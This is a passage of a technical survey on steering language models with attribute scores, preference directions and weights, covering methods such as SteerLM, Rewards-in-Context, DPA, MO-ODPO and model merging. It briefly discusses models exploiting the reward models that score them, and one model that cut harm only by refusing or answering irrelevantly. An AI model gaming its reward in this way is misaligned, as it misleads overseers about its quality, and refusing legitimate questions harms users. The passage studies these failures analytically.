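Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, make this their main criticism of SteerLM. Their example is a user who asks for a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. It may be impossible to summarise the play helpfully in a few words. Every training example pairs a prompt with scores that a real answer achieved, so the training data doesn't contain this combination for a prompt of this kind, and training doesn't determine what the model will do. It might write a good long summary, a useless short one, or something worse than either.

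Forbidding certain combinations of scores wouldn't solve the problem, because which combinations are possible depends on the prompt. "Canberra" is an excellent one-word answer to the question about Australia's capital. Users would have to know roughly which scores were achievable before asking each question, and few could do that.

Weights avoid this difficulty because some answer always has the highest weighted total, whatever the weights are. This is why Wang, Lin and colleagues have users specify a direction of trade-off instead of a level. Target scores also avoid it when a program chooses among finished answers. In the earlier table of answers A to D, no answer scores close to 90 on both helpfulness and brevity, but a program that picks the nearest answer would return B, which is a sensible choice. SteerLM instead generates a single answer, token by token, and nothing in the method measures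 how far that answer's scores are from the requested ones.

### Training the model to keep to the request

In their HelpSteer2 paper, Wang and colleagues from the SteerLM team acknowledge a more general version of this weakness, which is that the original method doesn't explicitly make answers follow the requested scores. The model is trained to predict the next token, and the scores matter only as far as they help with that. Once the first few sentences of an answer are long-winded, the model can predict more of the same without using the verbosity score.

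Their correction, SteerLM 2.0, starts by defining the ideal behaviour with Bayes' rule:

P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) · P(y | x)

When a user requests certain scores, the model should give each answer with a probability proportional to the chance that the answer has those scores multiplied by the chance that an ordinary model would write it. Suppose an ordinary model would give answer X 90% of the time and answer Y 10% of the time. X has a 5% chance of having the requested scores, and Y has a 60% chance. The products are 0.045 and 0.060, so the ideal model gives Y in about 57% of its replies.

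The ordinary model supplies the second probability. The first has to come from the reward model, which outputs a single number for each attribute rather than a probability. The researchers therefore turn each number into a bell-like curve, using a Beta distribution with a standard deviation of up to 0.4 points on the 0-to-4 scale. In theory, this also gives impossible requests a definite meaning. Nearly every answer now has some small chance of having any given scores, so the ideal model favours the answers that come closest to the requested scores.

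Training then moves SteerLM towards this ideal. The original SteerLM model writes ten answers to each of 20,000 prompts. Each answer gets a weight equal to its probability under the ideal model divided by its probability under the original one, rescaled so that the ten weights add up to 1. At first, training raises the probability of answers with weights above 0.1 and lowers the probability of those below. The researchers ran the procedure twice.

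On MT-Bench, a test of conversations with several instructions, the score rose from 8.17 to 8.28 out of 10. Scores on three other tests stayed level or fell slightly. The researchers trained SteerLM 2.0 on only one request, for scores of 4 on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 on complexity and verbosity. They say that in theory the method needs many different requests, but they were aiming for a good general assistant. So the published results can't show whether the correction fixed the problem it was designed for.

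In *Controllable Preference Optimization*, Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024) train the model more directly to match the requested scores. Users add a tag such as "Helpfulness:5" for each attribute they care about and leave the rest open. The model first learns from tagged examples, much as SteerLM does. It then trains on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely and the other less likely. An answer loses points the further it is from the requested score on each tagged attribute, and gains points for doing well on the untagged ones. Because users can leave some attributes open, they are also less likely to make an impossible request.

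GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10, and the table shows the results. The harmlessness test used 200 prompts designed to trick a model into misbehaving.

| Request | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness 5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| Honesty 5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| Harmlessness 5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |

This is much stronger steering than SteerLM achieved on toxicity. One tag can more than double the harmlessness score, though it also cuts helpfulness by three points. Guo and colleagues report an overall average of 7.69, well above the 6.71 of the best conventional method they trained on the same data. But the 7.69 combines the best result from each column, so it assumes that somebody sets the right tag for each kind of prompt. At any single setting, the model does no better on average than the conventional one. Guo and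 colleagues acknowledge that one tag can't handle every situation, and a user who leaves the setting on maximum helpfulness is poorly protected against harmful prompts.

Asking for the top score doesn't guarantee getting it either. *Unified Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that a model trained on pairs of answers, with each answer's reward added to its prompt, still produced toxic and unreadable answers when asked for the maximum reward at test time.

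A later reimplementation of SteerLM suggests that phrases may work better than numbers. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 sort answers into four categories, from "Harmful" to "Harmless and very helpful". They trained one small model with these phrases in its prompts and another with the equivalent numbers, such as harmful 0 and helpful 2. With phrases, the number of answers in the best category rose by 49% and the number of harmful ones halved. The model trained with numbers also became less harmful, but it did so by refusing questions or giving irrelevant replies, and it didn't become more helpful.

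The model with numbers also reached a very high perplexity, which measures how improbable its text is under a reference model. High perplexity isn't always a fault, since the answers people had preferred in the original data scored about 190, so high that the researchers left them off their graph. But this model's writing was also bad. When asked what to put in a sister's shampoo bottle as a prank, it wrote several times that the sister was not a person living in the world.

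This was not a faithful replication of SteerLM. The model had 2.8 billion parameters instead of 43 billion, and the scores came from GPT-3.5. Training ran for 20 rounds on the model's own answers, whereas SteerLM used a large dataset of existing answers and one optional extra round. A small model may also know what "very helpful" means from its earlier training but have to learn what "helpful:2" means from scratch. Still, the comparison suggests that numbers are harder to learn than phrases when a few phrases would cover all the levels.

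### Rewards-in-Context: from weights to scores

SteerLM accepts target scores but not weights. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) also puts scores in the prompt, but it lets the user supply weights as a preference vector, which a formula converts into target scores.

The first stage of training resembles SteerLM's third step. Separate reward models score every answer in a dataset, and the scores go into the prompt, rounded to one decimal place, each after a marker that identifies the attribute. Because the reward models use different scales, the researchers first rescale each attribute's scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

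The second stage deals with a shortage of good examples. Most answers in the data have middling scores on every attribute, and few lie near the Pareto front. The researchers therefore have the model answer 20,000 prompts, asking for the maximum score on every attribute except one and a random score on the last. They keep only the answers that score in the top 30% on at least one attribute. The model then trains on these answers and on the original answers that pass the same filter.

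The system converts weights to scores when someone uses the model. A linear rule, under which a weight of 0.8 requests a score 80% of the way from the lowest to the highest in the data, works poorly because weights express how much attributes matter relative to each other, not which scores the user wants. A user who weights two attributes equally would request the midpoint on both, even where an answer exists that is better on both.

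Yang and colleagues instead ask which scores would give the highest weighted total if the achievable scores had a simple shape. Let z₁ and z₂ be the two scores as fractions of their ranges. The rule maximises w₁z₁ + w₂z₂, subject to

(z₁ᵖ + z₂ᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ 1

With p = 2, the achievable scores fill a quarter of a circle, and the solution is to divide each weight by the square root of the sum of squared weights. As p grows, the shape bulges towards a square. At p = ∞ it is a square, so there is no trade-off and the best request is the maximum on everything, whatever the weights. That would make the weights pointless, so the researchers adjusted the rule by hand. With N attributes, any attribute whose weight is at least 1/N gets its maximum score as the target. For the others:

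target = minimum + N × weight × (maximum − minimum)

With two attributes, 1/N is 0.5. If the weights are (0.8, 0.2), the first is above 0.5, so its target is the maximum. The second target is 2 × 0.2 = 40% of the way up its range. If both attributes ran from −2 to 3, the targets in the prompt would be 3 and 0, while the linear rule would give 2 and −1. The table lists the targets as percentages of the range.

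| Weights | Linear rule | p = 2 | p = ∞, as adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 50%, 50% | 71%, 71% | 100%, 100% |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 60%, 40% | 83%, 55% | 100%, 80% |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 80%, 20% | 97%, 24% | 100%, 40% |
| (1, 0) | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |

In the experiments, the rules for p = 2 and p = ∞ performed almost equally well, and both beat the linear rule. Yang and colleagues chose p = ∞ because it is simpler. With three attributes, however, this rule can produce the same prompt for users who disagree about which attribute matters most. For example, users with weights (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) both have their first two weights above one third, so both request the maximum on the first two attributes and 30% on the third.

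The rule also reintroduces impossible requests, this time by design. Equal weights become a request for the highest score in the data on both attributes, which no answer can achieve if the attributes conflict at all. The method works only if the model responds to such a request with a good compromise. The second stage of training helps because the model attempts requests for very high scores and then learns from the scores it achieved.

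The results suggest that this usually succeeds on average. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to trade helpfulness against harmlessness and against humour, and to trade faithfulness against readers' preferences when summarising Reddit posts. They compared Rewards-in-Context with multi-objective RLHF, which trains a separate model by reinforcement learning for each preference vector, and Rewarded Soups, which trains one model per attribute and blends their parameters. Averaged over 2,000 test prompts, Rewards-in-Context achieved better combinations of scores than either. The same reward models scored both the training data and the test answers, so these are gains in measured reward, and people might not notice all of them.

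The method is also cheap. The table shows the computation needed for two attributes, in hours of work for one graphics processor.

| Method | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| Multi-objective RLHF, five preference vectors | 1,477.1 |
| Rewarded Soups | 622.7 |
| Rewards-in-Context, first stage only | 54.0 |
| Rewards-in-Context with one round of the second stage | 103.6 |
| Rewards-in-Context with two rounds of the second stage | 153.2 |

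With two rounds, Rewards-in-Context needs about 10% of the computation of multi-objective RLHF when the comparison includes five preference vectors. Multi-objective RLHF takes about 295 hours for each vector, so Rewards-in-Context would need about half as much computation even if there were only one. A sixth vector would add another 295 hours to multi-objective RLHF and nothing to Rewards-in-Context. For a product in which every user might have different weights, this difference matters more than the 10% figure.

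### What became of score conditioning

In 2026, researchers were still training models to respond to numbers, but many had moved the numbers out of the prompt or replaced them. *UC-MOA* (2025) uses special symbols instead of scores, partly because models can be oversensitive to numbers in their prompts. Each symbol stands for a utility function, a formula that assigns a value to any combination of scores. These functions needn't be linear, so a symbol could express a preference for a compromise that no list of weights can select. But users have to choose from a fixed library and can't set their own values.

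*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) conditions a model on a different number, which sets how much to guard against the worst outcomes. It compares putting the number in the prompt with feeding it into the model's attention mechanism or into the scores from which the model picks its next token. The prompt version adds no parameters, while the others add 1% to 3%. The paper also tests risk levels absent from training, which any scheme with a continuous control has to handle. *ORBIT* (2026) needs no training and steers HelpSteer's attributes by rotating the model's internal activations as it writes. One of its measures is the gain on the least improved attribute, so a method can't score well on that measure by raising helpfulness alone.

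The largest departure is to condition the model during pretraining, the first phase of training, in which it learns to predict text from the web. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, argue that controls in a prompt are fragile because the prompt also carries ordinary text. A model uses everything it has read so far to guess what kind of text comes next, so a few sentences in a different style can outweigh an instruction. Their model, Mancelle-3B, has a separate channel for controls, which the part of the model that writes text can read but can't change.

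The controls are 844 text features that the researchers extracted from the internal activity of another model, each with a short description. During pretraining, the channel indicates which features are present or absent in the next passage. The researchers also cut documents at about 15% of the boundaries between passages and joined the pieces to unrelated ones. At those points the earlier text doesn't help predict what follows, so the model has to rely on the channel. This addresses the weakness in SteerLM's loss, where the scores add little once the answer's own words reveal its style.

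For comparison, Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of a conventional model of similar size. One was prompted with a SteerLM-style list of features with levels from 0 to 10, and the other with instructions in plain words. An AI judge rated how clearly each reply expressed a requested concept, from 0 to 2. The researchers then trained another model to write text that would remove the concept from the reply, and counted how many successfully steered concepts it removed.

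| Method | Concept score before the attack | Concepts removed by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SteerLM-style list | 1.13 | 11 of 33 |
| Instructions in words | 1.61 | 21 of 47 |
| Mancelle-3B's control channel | 1.31 | 2 of 37 |

Written instructions again steered the model more strongly than a list of levels, although Castillo and colleagues note that the set-up favoured the instructions, which took the same form in training and testing. The control channel was by far the hardest to override, but it reduced quality, and fluency scored only 0.97 out of 2 at the strongest setting. The concepts were mostly subjects to bring into a reply, such as electrical circuits, and the levels in the SteerLM-style list were derived automatically from the concept's description. The experiment therefore measured whether a requested concept appeared, not whether level 7 produced more of it than level 3.

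Building controls in during pretraining also makes the choice of attributes harder to change. Castillo and colleagues used a broad set of features because a developer who hand-picked a few would have to repeat the pretraining to add another. With SteerLM, adding an attribute takes new ratings and another round of fine-tuning.

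## Asking for a direction: directional preference alignment

Wang and colleagues, whose *Romeo and Juliet* example showed that a SteerLM user could make an impossible request, proposed directional preference alignment (DPA) to address this problem. DPA users specify how much extra length a gain in helpfulness is worth, rather than how helpful or long an answer should be, and the model tries to give the best answer for that trade-off.

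### Preferences with a minus sign

Picture a graph with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and verbosity on the vertical axis, so that every answer is a point. A preference is an arrow from the origin, and the best answer is the one that lies furthest in the arrow's direction. In symbols, the preference v has one entry per attribute, and an answer's reward is the dot product of v with the answer's scores:

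reward = v · s = v₁s₁ + v₂s₂ + … + vₙsₙ

This is the usual weighted sum, except that the squares of the weights add up to 1 instead of the weights themselves. This makes v a unit vector, meaning its length is 1. Only its direction matters, because doubling the length would double every reward and leave the ranking unchanged. The weights can also be negative. The usual convention handles negative weights badly because weights of 1 and −1, for example, add up to 0 and can't be rescaled to add up to 1.

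A negative weight makes an attribute count against an answer. DPA needs one because it scores verbosity, which many users want less of. The table rescores the four answers from the earlier example, with verbosity (100 minus brevity) in place of brevity.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Reward for v = (1, 0) | Reward for v = (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 80 | 70 | 8 |
| B | 60 | 40 | 60 | 24 |
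| C | 64 | 62 | 64 | 14 |
| D | 55 | 50 | 55 | 14 |

A user who cares only about helpfulness gets A. With weights of (0.8, −0.6), verbosity lowers A's score by 48 points and B's by only 24, so B scores higher overall. The choice switches from A to B when the direction is about 14° below the helpfulness axis.

The minus sign is mostly a convenience, because the direction (0.8, −0.6) ranks these answers in the same order as weights of about 0.57 on helpfulness and 0.43 on brevity. Neither a direction nor ordinary weights can select the compromise, C.

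Users can't ask for the impossible by choosing a direction, just as they can't with ordinary weights, because some answer always lies furthest in that direction. That answer might be 200 words long for a summary of a play and one word long for the capital of Australia. But users can't ask for a particular length this way.

The model receives the direction as text in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. In the model card for the released version, Wang multiplies each entry by 100 and rounds it, so a user with v = (0.8, −0.6) would add "Your response should maximize weighted rating = helpfulness\*80 + verbosity\*-60". The card's example uses a direction of −15°, or weights of 97 and −26, and asks for a summary of *Romeo and Juliet*. The response is a little over 200 words long and ends with a paragraph about the play's adaptations. A more negative verbosity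 weight should remove that paragraph.

### Keeping the best of sixteen

The model needs good answers for many directions to learn what the numbers mean, and no dataset contained such answers. DPA therefore has the model write its own answers and keeps the best ones, a technique called rejection sampling.

A reward model does the choosing. Wang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback together, with scores from 0 to 100. Their "helpfulness" is the average of UltraFeedback's ratings for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, so users can't ask for more truthfulness by itself. The verbosity score comes from HelpSteer. A round of training then has four steps:

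1. Take a prompt and draw five directions at random.
2. For each direction, have the current model write 16 answers with that direction in the system prompt.
3. Compute v · s for each answer, keep the highest and discard the other 15.
4. Fine-tune a model on the kept answers, each with its prompt and direction.

Suppose answers A to D were among the candidates for one prompt. The direction (1, 0) would keep A and the direction (0.8, −0.6) would keep B. The training data would then contain the same prompt with two different answers, and only the numbers in the system prompt would determine which one the model should write.

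Wang and colleagues ran four rounds, each taking about 60 GPU hours. They split the prompts in half and alternated between the halves, so the model writing the answers had never trained on those prompts and couldn't repeat memorised replies. Each round restarted from the same supervised model and trained it on the newest answers. About 15% of the data was original UltraFeedback answers, included to keep the model from forgetting.

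Before the first round, the supervised model had never seen a direction, so changing the numbers in its prompt wouldn't reliably change its answers. A model learns very little from choices among near-identical answers. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a SteerLM model on half of the data and had it write 80 answers to each prompt in the other half, requesting many combinations of helpfulness and verbosity. SteerLM's weakness with impossible requests probably did little damage here, because the reward model could score any poor answers and filter them out.

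They sampled directions uniformly between 0°, which rewards only helpfulness, and −45°, which penalizes verbosity as much as it rewards helpfulness. They left out positive angles because helpfulness and verbosity scores rise together, so a model optimized for helpfulness writes longer answers even without a bonus for length. They don't give a similar argument for the lower limit, but past −45° the penalty for a point of verbosity exceeds the reward for a point of helpfulness, and at −90° the ideal answer is the shortest one, regardless of how helpful it is.

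Both limits are choices about what users can ask for. As ordinary weights on helpfulness and brevity, the range runs from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), so users can't weight brevity above helpfulness. They also can't ask for length for its own sake, as a parent might for a bedtime story.

### Results by its own scorer and by another

Wang and colleagues compared DPA with the supervised model it started from, a SteerLM model, and Zephyr-β, which was among the best models of its size when it came out. All of them derive from Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Zephyr-β's makers trained it by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

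On 2,000 validation prompts, the researchers tried ten evenly spaced directions and averaged the reward model's scores at each. From the first round on, DPA had higher average helpfulness scores than all three rivals at the same verbosity, and each round improved on earlier rounds in the same way. For SteerLM, the researchers requested five levels of verbosity, each with the highest helpfulness found alongside it in UltraFeedback, but a combination that some answer achieved on one prompt may be out of reach on another.

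DPA's results were less impressive on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with reference answers that GPT-4-turbo wrote. DPA beat SteerLM again but was only competitive with DPO. Wang and colleagues suggest that their reward model and GPT-4-turbo rank answers differently, and that fitting one closely doesn't guarantee success with the other.

Selecting the highest-scoring answers makes this gap likely. If 16 answers were equally good and the reward model's scores had random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the top score would overstate its answer's quality by about 9 points on average. Purely random errors would mostly cancel out over thousands of prompts. But if the reward model overrates a confident tone, for example, confident answers are selected more often, the next model writes more of them, and the measured reward rises with no gain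 to the user. After four rounds, a high score from the same reward model shows that the optimisation worked, but it is much weaker evidence that the answers are better. Nothing in the process guards against changes in attributes the reward model doesn't measure, such as harmfulness.

The other possible explanation is that the judge favoured longer answers, as language models used as judges tend to do. AlpacaEval also doesn't give its judge the user's request for brevity, so a shorter answer could lose even if it was what the user wanted. The test may therefore be unfair to DPA's more concise settings. Using a different scorer that is given the requested trade-off would separate the two explanations.

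In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) ran a similar test on other methods. They rescored finished answers for helpfulness and harmlessness with reward models not used in training. Rewards-in-Context had scored well under the original reward models, but its scores collapsed under the new ones, while their own method, MAESTRO, stayed ahead. They didn't test DPA, so we don't know how it would have done.

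Even if its results hold, the Mistral experiment covers an easy case. Length is easy for anyone to see, and it is more a matter of style than of values. A direction over two attributes is also a single angle, so five samples per prompt cover a 45° range closely. Six attributes would require five angles, and six settings of each would make 7,776 combinations. A model may not need to see them all if it can generalise from nearby ones, but an experiment with two attributes can't test that. Results from a 7-billion-parameter model are also a poor guide to how well a much larger one would follow the requested weights.

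### Outside the trained range

The model card recommends a helpfulness weight of at least 71, which corresponds to 45°, but doesn't mention that the model never trained on positive verbosity weights. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested the released model on positive verbosity weights, at angles from +10° to +45°.

They compared generating five answers in the requested direction with generating one answer in each of five directions within 30° of it. In both cases, a reward model picks the answer that best fits the original request. If the model handles unfamiliar directions badly, using neighbouring directions should help more as the requested direction moves further from the trained range. The table shows how often judges preferred the answer from the neighbouring directions on HelpSteer2 prompts, for both DPA and an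 ordinary instruction-following version of Mistral.

| Judge | DPA at +20° | DPA at +45° | Ordinary Mistral at +20° | Ordinary Mistral at +45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.8% | 68.8% | 58.9% | 94.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 60.9% | 53.4% | 83.5% |
| Human raters | 50.6% | 72.1% | 55.6% | 85.5% |

The DPA columns fit the prediction, and the human ratings support it. But ordinary Mistral gained more, although it had no directional training and so no trained range to go outside. Mistral's gains were much smaller on the other two datasets. Part of the benefit may come from using five different prompts, which gives a more varied set of answers to choose from. The selection step may also contain a mistake. Mao and colleagues took the reward model's sixth output as verbosity, but Wang and colleagues place all five HelpSteer attributes, including verbosity, in the first five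 outputs. The experiment therefore gives some reason to distrust DPA outside its range, but it doesn't show how badly DPA performs there.

### Learning from the losing answers

DPA trains only on the answers it keeps. The discarded answers show what a user who chose that direction doesn't want, and later methods use DPO to learn from them too.

DPO reuses the Bradley–Terry formula, in which d is the difference between two answers' scores, but it replaces each score with a measure of how much likelier the language model has become to write that answer since training began:

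d = β [log(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻))]

Here y⁺ is the better answer and y⁻ is the worse one. π is the current model's probability of writing an answer, π₀ is the starting model's, and β is a constant. Training increases d, so the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one.

*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended this to several attributes with a method called MODPO. It uses pairs of answers that people compared on one attribute, such as helpfulness, and adjusts d by the weighted difference in the other attributes' scores. If the more helpful answer is also the more harmful one, training pushes the model towards it less strongly. MODPO needed about a third of the computation of multi-objective RLHF, but it still trains a separate model for every preference vector, so users would have to choose from the vectors already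 trained.

*Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) puts the weights back into the prompt. Its method, MO-ODPO, draws a random preference vector, rounds the weights to one decimal place and adds a line such as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2". The current model writes two answers, reward models score them on each attribute, and the answer with the higher weighted total becomes y⁺. A DPO update then trains the model on this pair. Each comparison takes two new answers instead of DPA's sixteen, and the model learns from its latest answers without waiting for the next round.

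Gupta and colleagues used MO-ODPO to train two sizes of Google's PaLM 2, once to balance helpfulness against harmlessness and once to balance a summary's quality against its faithfulness to the source. Across 11 settings of the weights, MO-ODPO offered better combinations of scores than Rewards-in-Context and than a model trained by reinforcement learning with the same kind of prompt. The only method it didn't dominate was a blend of two models, each trained with online DPO on a single attribute. The blend reached higher scores on either attribute alone but balanced them less well.

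They also used Gemini 1.0 Ultra as an outside judge, because a model can exploit the reward models used to train it. The judge compared answers at weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). To win on a prompt, a method had to do better on one attribute and at least tie on the other. MO-ODPO won more often than each rival, by 3% to 15%, with the smallest lead over the reinforcement learning model. This is better evidence than DPA's validation scores, though it covers only two weight settings and involves no human raters.

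One example prompt is a request for advice on using a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller. With helpfulness weighted at 0.8, the reinforcement learning model suggested making up skills for a fake CV, while MO-ODPO advised against the idea and listed the risks. With harmlessness weighted at 0.8, both models refused.

### Which weights to train on

MO-ODPO's steering depended on how often training sampled extreme weights. On helpfulness and harmlessness, too many extreme weights made the model either helpful or harmless, with nothing in between. On summaries, too many balanced weights made it produce much the same trade-off whatever the user asked for. Gupta and colleagues could avoid both failures by tuning the distribution of weights for each task, but they still conclude that weights can guide the outcome, not guarantee it.

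During training, MAESTRO automatically shifts the sampling towards the weights that the current model handles worst, and it uses ordinary reinforcement learning instead of comparisons. It took 8.95 GPU hours, against 20.12 for Rewards-in-Context. Lee and colleagues also trained a model on one pair of attributes and tested it on another, changing only the text of the prompt. The trained model's scores covered four to five times the range of the untrained model's with the same prompts. It seems to have learned something general about following weights, which matters if developers want to add attributes later.

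Answers written under different weights can also be too alike. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, found that the scores of MO-ODPO's answers overlapped heavily from one preference vector to the next. Their method, MI-EPO, adds a second loss term that takes an answer written under one preference vector and lowers its probability under another vector drawn at random. The table gives the average weighted total of the reward-model scores, using the requested weights.

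| Attributes | Base model | Rewards-in-Context | MO-ODPO | MI-EPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, harmlessness | Alpaca-7B | 0.58 | 0.82 | 1.01 |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness | Qwen3-8B | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness, humour | Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

MI-EPO is ahead in every comparison, but its lead over MO-ODPO is small on the newer Qwen3-8B with two attributes. The extra term can also favor different answers when the users' weights don't justify them. In the earlier example, users with helpfulness weights of 0.95 and 0.85 should both get answer A, but the term would make A less likely for one of them because the model had written it for the other.

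All these methods pass the weights to the model as text. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) instead uses the weights to control the mix of two adapters, which are small sets of parameters added to the model, and reports better results from the same number of sampled answers.

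## Putting the weights into the model's parameters or its decoding

A preference vector doesn't have to reach the model as text. A developer can use its numbers to blend the parameters of several trained models, to adjust a single model trained for the purpose, or to combine several models' predictions as they write. With most of these methods the numbers act through arithmetic, so the model doesn't have to learn what "Helpfulness: 0.8" means. (Researchers often call a network's parameters its weights as well. Here, weights are always attribute weights.)

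### Merging models that each learned one attribute

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, start from one instruction-trained model and make a copy for each attribute. They train each copy by reinforcement learning on its own reward model and nothing else. When a user supplies a preference vector, they average the copies' parameters:

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ

Here θᵢ is the full list of parameters of the copy trained on attribute i. With weights (0.8, 0.2), a parameter that is 0.50 in the helpful copy and 0.40 in the brief copy becomes 0.48. A new weight vector requires another such average but no further training.

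It isn't obvious that this should work. A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, and averaging two networks trained from scratch generally fails. But fine-tuning moves the parameters only a little way from their shared starting point, θ₀. For a small change δ, the scores f that the network gives to possible next tokens change almost in proportion:

f(θ₀ + δ) ≈ f(θ₀) + ∇f(θ₀) · δ

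where ∇f is the rate at which the scores change with each parameter. If training moved one copy by δ₁ and the other by δ₂, their average lies at θ₀ + w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂. Its scores are then roughly w₁ times the first copy's plus w₂ times the second's. The merged model behaves almost as if both copies were running and somebody averaged their predictions, but it costs no more to run than one copy. In an image-captioning test, Rame and colleagues found that running both copies worked better still, at twice the cost.

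Averaging predictions does not guarantee good rewards, so the method also depends on two hypotheses. The first is that a merged model scores at least as well on every attribute as the weighted average of the copies' scores. If the helpful copy scores 6 for helpfulness and 2 for brevity, and the brief copy scores 2 and 6, an equal blend should score at least 4 on both. The second is that the merged models lie on the Pareto front, so training directly on a weighted total of the rewards would not beat them. Rame and colleagues prove approximate versions of both hypotheses only for a simplified case, in which each reward is a quadratic function of the parameters, so the main support is experimental.

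One experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained to summarise texts, with one reward for completeness and one for factual accuracy. The merged models were compared with multi-objective RLHF by the area between each method's results and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. Merging scored 0.367 on news articles, against 0.340 for multi-objective RLHF, and 1.176 against 1.186 on Reddit posts. Merging therefore did nearly as well with two training runs as multi-objective RLHF did with a separate run for every weight vector.

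In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) applied merging to conflicting preferences. They defined three pairs: an answer for a schoolchild or for a PhD student, a concise answer or a thorough one, and a friendly answer or an unfriendly one. GPT-4 replaced human raters in judging which of two answers better fitted a given preference. The researchers trained one model for each of the six preferences and merged three at a time, one from each pair, to cover eight possible users. The table shows each method's average win rate against the others over 50 prompts.

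| Method | GPT-4 as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.6% | 46.7% |
| Preferences described in the prompt, no extra training | 51.7% | 44.7% |
| One model trained by reinforcement learning on all eight combinations | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| Merged models | 55.2% | 55.3% |

In direct comparisons, GPT-4 chose the merged models over the jointly trained one 53% of the time, but the 24 crowd workers did so only 44% of the time. The human result deserves more trust because GPT-4 had also supplied the training labels. It suggests that training models separately and merging them works somewhat less well than joint training, though merging still works better than describing the preferences in words to this small 2023 model.

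The case for merging is strongest when the list of preferences keeps growing. Jang and colleagues added a sassy style and a sarcastic one, which doubled the number of combinations to 16. The jointly trained model had to be retrained on all 16, while merging needed only two more models. With GPT-4 as judge, the merged models won 59% of the comparisons. However, the experiment switched each preference fully on or off and didn't test the intermediate weights that the formula allows.

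### One model trained across many vectors

A merged model for a user with weights (0.6, 0.4) combines models trained separately at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it has never been trained at the user's own weights. Training a single weight-conditioned policy on many weight vectors avoids this, and the user's vector can still be put into the model's parameters.

Conditional Language Policy, from Kaiwen Wang, Rahul Kidambi and colleagues (2024), is an early framework for steering a model with user-chosen reward weights. As Karouzos and Aletras describe it in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, one version puts the weight vector in the prompt and another uses it to combine sets of learned parameters. In both versions, the vector also weights the rewards during training. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* builds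 on the parameter version. Its model keeps most parameters the same for every user and has several sets of additions for the rest, which it mixes according to the requested level of caution. This controlled the model more reliably than putting a number in the prompt. The model needs a small extra network to convert the level of caution into mixing proportions, whereas a preference vector can supply them directly.

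Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, put the vector inside an adapter. Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by large matrices of parameters. A common kind of adapter leaves such a matrix, W₀, frozen and adds the product of two thin ones, BA. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it has 16 million entries, while B and A might have 64,000 between them. Panacea writes the added part as a sum of very simple matrices, each with its own strength:

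W = W₀ + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ + s(w₁p₁q₁ᵀ + … + wₙpₙqₙᵀ)

Each term such as u₁v₁ᵀ is a column of numbers multiplied by a row. Training sets the columns, the rows and the strengths σ, which are the same for every user. (In an exact singular value decomposition, the strengths are the matrix's singular values.) The last n terms use the user's attribute weights as their strengths, so doubling the weight on helpfulness doubles the strength of one term in every adapted matrix. Training also sets a separate scale s for each matrix. Without it, weights close to 1 could dominate the other strengths, which mostly lie between 0.01 and 0.00001.

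At each training step, Zhong and colleagues draw a random preference vector, insert it and adjust the adapter to improve a combined objective. One way to combine the attributes is the usual weighted sum. The other is the Tchebycheff rule, which looks at how far each attribute falls short of an ideal level z and tries to make the worst weighted shortfall as small as possible:

maximise the smallest of wᵢ(sᵢ − zᵢ)

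In the earlier table of four answers, the best scores were 70 for helpfulness and 60 for brevity. With these as the ideal and weights of (0.8, 0.2), answers A and B both have a worst weighted shortfall of 8, and D has one of 12. Answer C falls 6 points short on helpfulness and 22 on brevity, or 4.8 and 4.4 after weighting. Its worst weighted shortfall is therefore 4.8, the smallest of the four, so C is selected. No weighted sum could select C. The drawback is that the weights are no longer exchange rates between attributes. They set how much each shortfall matters, and a gain on an attribute that isn't the worst doesn't change an answer's score.

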